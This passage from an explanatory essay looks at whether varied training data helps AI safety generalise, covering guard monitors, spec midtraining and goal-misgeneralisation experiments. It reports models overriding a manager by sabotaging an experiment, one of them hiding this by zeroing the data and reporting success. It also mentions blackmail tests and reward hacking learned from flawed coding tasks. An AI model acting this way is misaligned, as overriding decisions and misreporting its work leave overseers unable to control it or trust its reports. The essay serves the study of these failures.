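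Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to the chat environments and made the opening instructions more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them. Misbehaviour in the agent tests still fell substantially, without a separate patch for blackmail. A plausible explanation is that good behaviour had previously been tied to the chat format, and the new environments broke that link.

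But varied situations were not enough without good answers. Training on the advice data cut misbehaviour from 22 to about 1 per cent, and a model had revised every answer in that data to fit Claude's constitution. Without this revision, the rate was 19 per cent, although the situations were just as varied. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the answers.

Anthropic has since proposed a related method called model spec midtraining. Before training on examples of good behaviour, the model trains on varied documents that explain the rules and the reasons for them. These documents are meant to clarify which principle the examples illustrate, since the examples alone leave this open, much as the original CoinRun levels left open whether the target was the coin or the wall.

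Other results from 2026 are less favourable to variety. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studied guard models, which read conversations and flag misbehaviour. The researchers had seven collections of failures, each of a different kind. To test detection of one kind, they compared a guard trained on all six other collections with six guards each trained on one of them.

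The broadly trained guard was consistently better than the six separate guards at detecting scheming, but it was no better or even worse at detecting some other failures. The comparison was demanding because the six guards counted as successful if any of them flagged a conversation. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that a guard trained on many failures will detect a new one.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests why safety may be harder to generalise than skill. Its experiments compared systems that imitated a safe teacher with systems that imitated a teacher that did the same tasks but ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks, because what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. For instance, deleting a file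 may be the purpose of one task but cause serious damage in another. More examples from a limited range of tasks may therefore not be enough to make safety generalise.

Searches for new failures in released models give mixed results too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a fictional AI project where a manager had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them, for example by replacing the data with zeros and reporting success.

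None of the Claude models hid any interference, which is what Anthropic would hope for after broader safety training. But neither did models from OpenAI, xAI or DeepSeek, so Anthropic's methods may not be the reason. Claude Opus 4.6 openly blocked or changed the experiment in 13 of 20 runs, and the newer Opus 4.8 did so in 5. The researchers had adjusted the scenario to provoke particular models, so these rates don't rank the models fairly. The runs still show that models can override people in situations unlike the original blackmail tests.

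### When variety works

Varied data can remove a shortcut only if it includes examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, no matter how many examples there are. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow gem in many different mazes. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star. The gem's colour and shape were the same in every maze, so the agent couldn't learn from training which of them mattered.

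Developers also can't safely guess which feature an agent will rely on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result in the gem experiment.

The exceptions also have to be common enough to affect training, or the training method has to give them extra weight.

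The labels or rewards must also be correct in unusual cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but rewards are most likely to be wrong in such cases. If a faulty reward penalises the intended behaviour in a rare level, a well-behaved agent will have high regret there, and a program that selects high-regret levels will repeatedly train it on that level. A varied set of flawed coding tasks can also teach a model to hack, as happened with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS.

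Training on varied data also has to update the parts of the network that need to change. Alavi retrained only the last layer on edited pictures. This raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7 per cent for the birds, where the network had already learned useful features from ImageNet. For the cats and dogs it reached only 19.0 per cent, because that network had learned the added marks instead of learning to recognise the animals well.

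Adding variety late can be less effective for goals too. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one target and then on another, and found that the agents still placed some value on the first target's features after the second stage. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained to seek red crosses and then red diamonds may mostly learn to seek red things. Reversing the order of the targets could change the result considerably, whereas in Alavi's linear model the order of patches makes no difference once all are in place.

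These agents saw only one target at a time, so the experiment didn't test training with both present from the start. But it is a reason to mix varied examples into training early, before a proxy becomes established, instead of adding them one kind at a time as failures appear.
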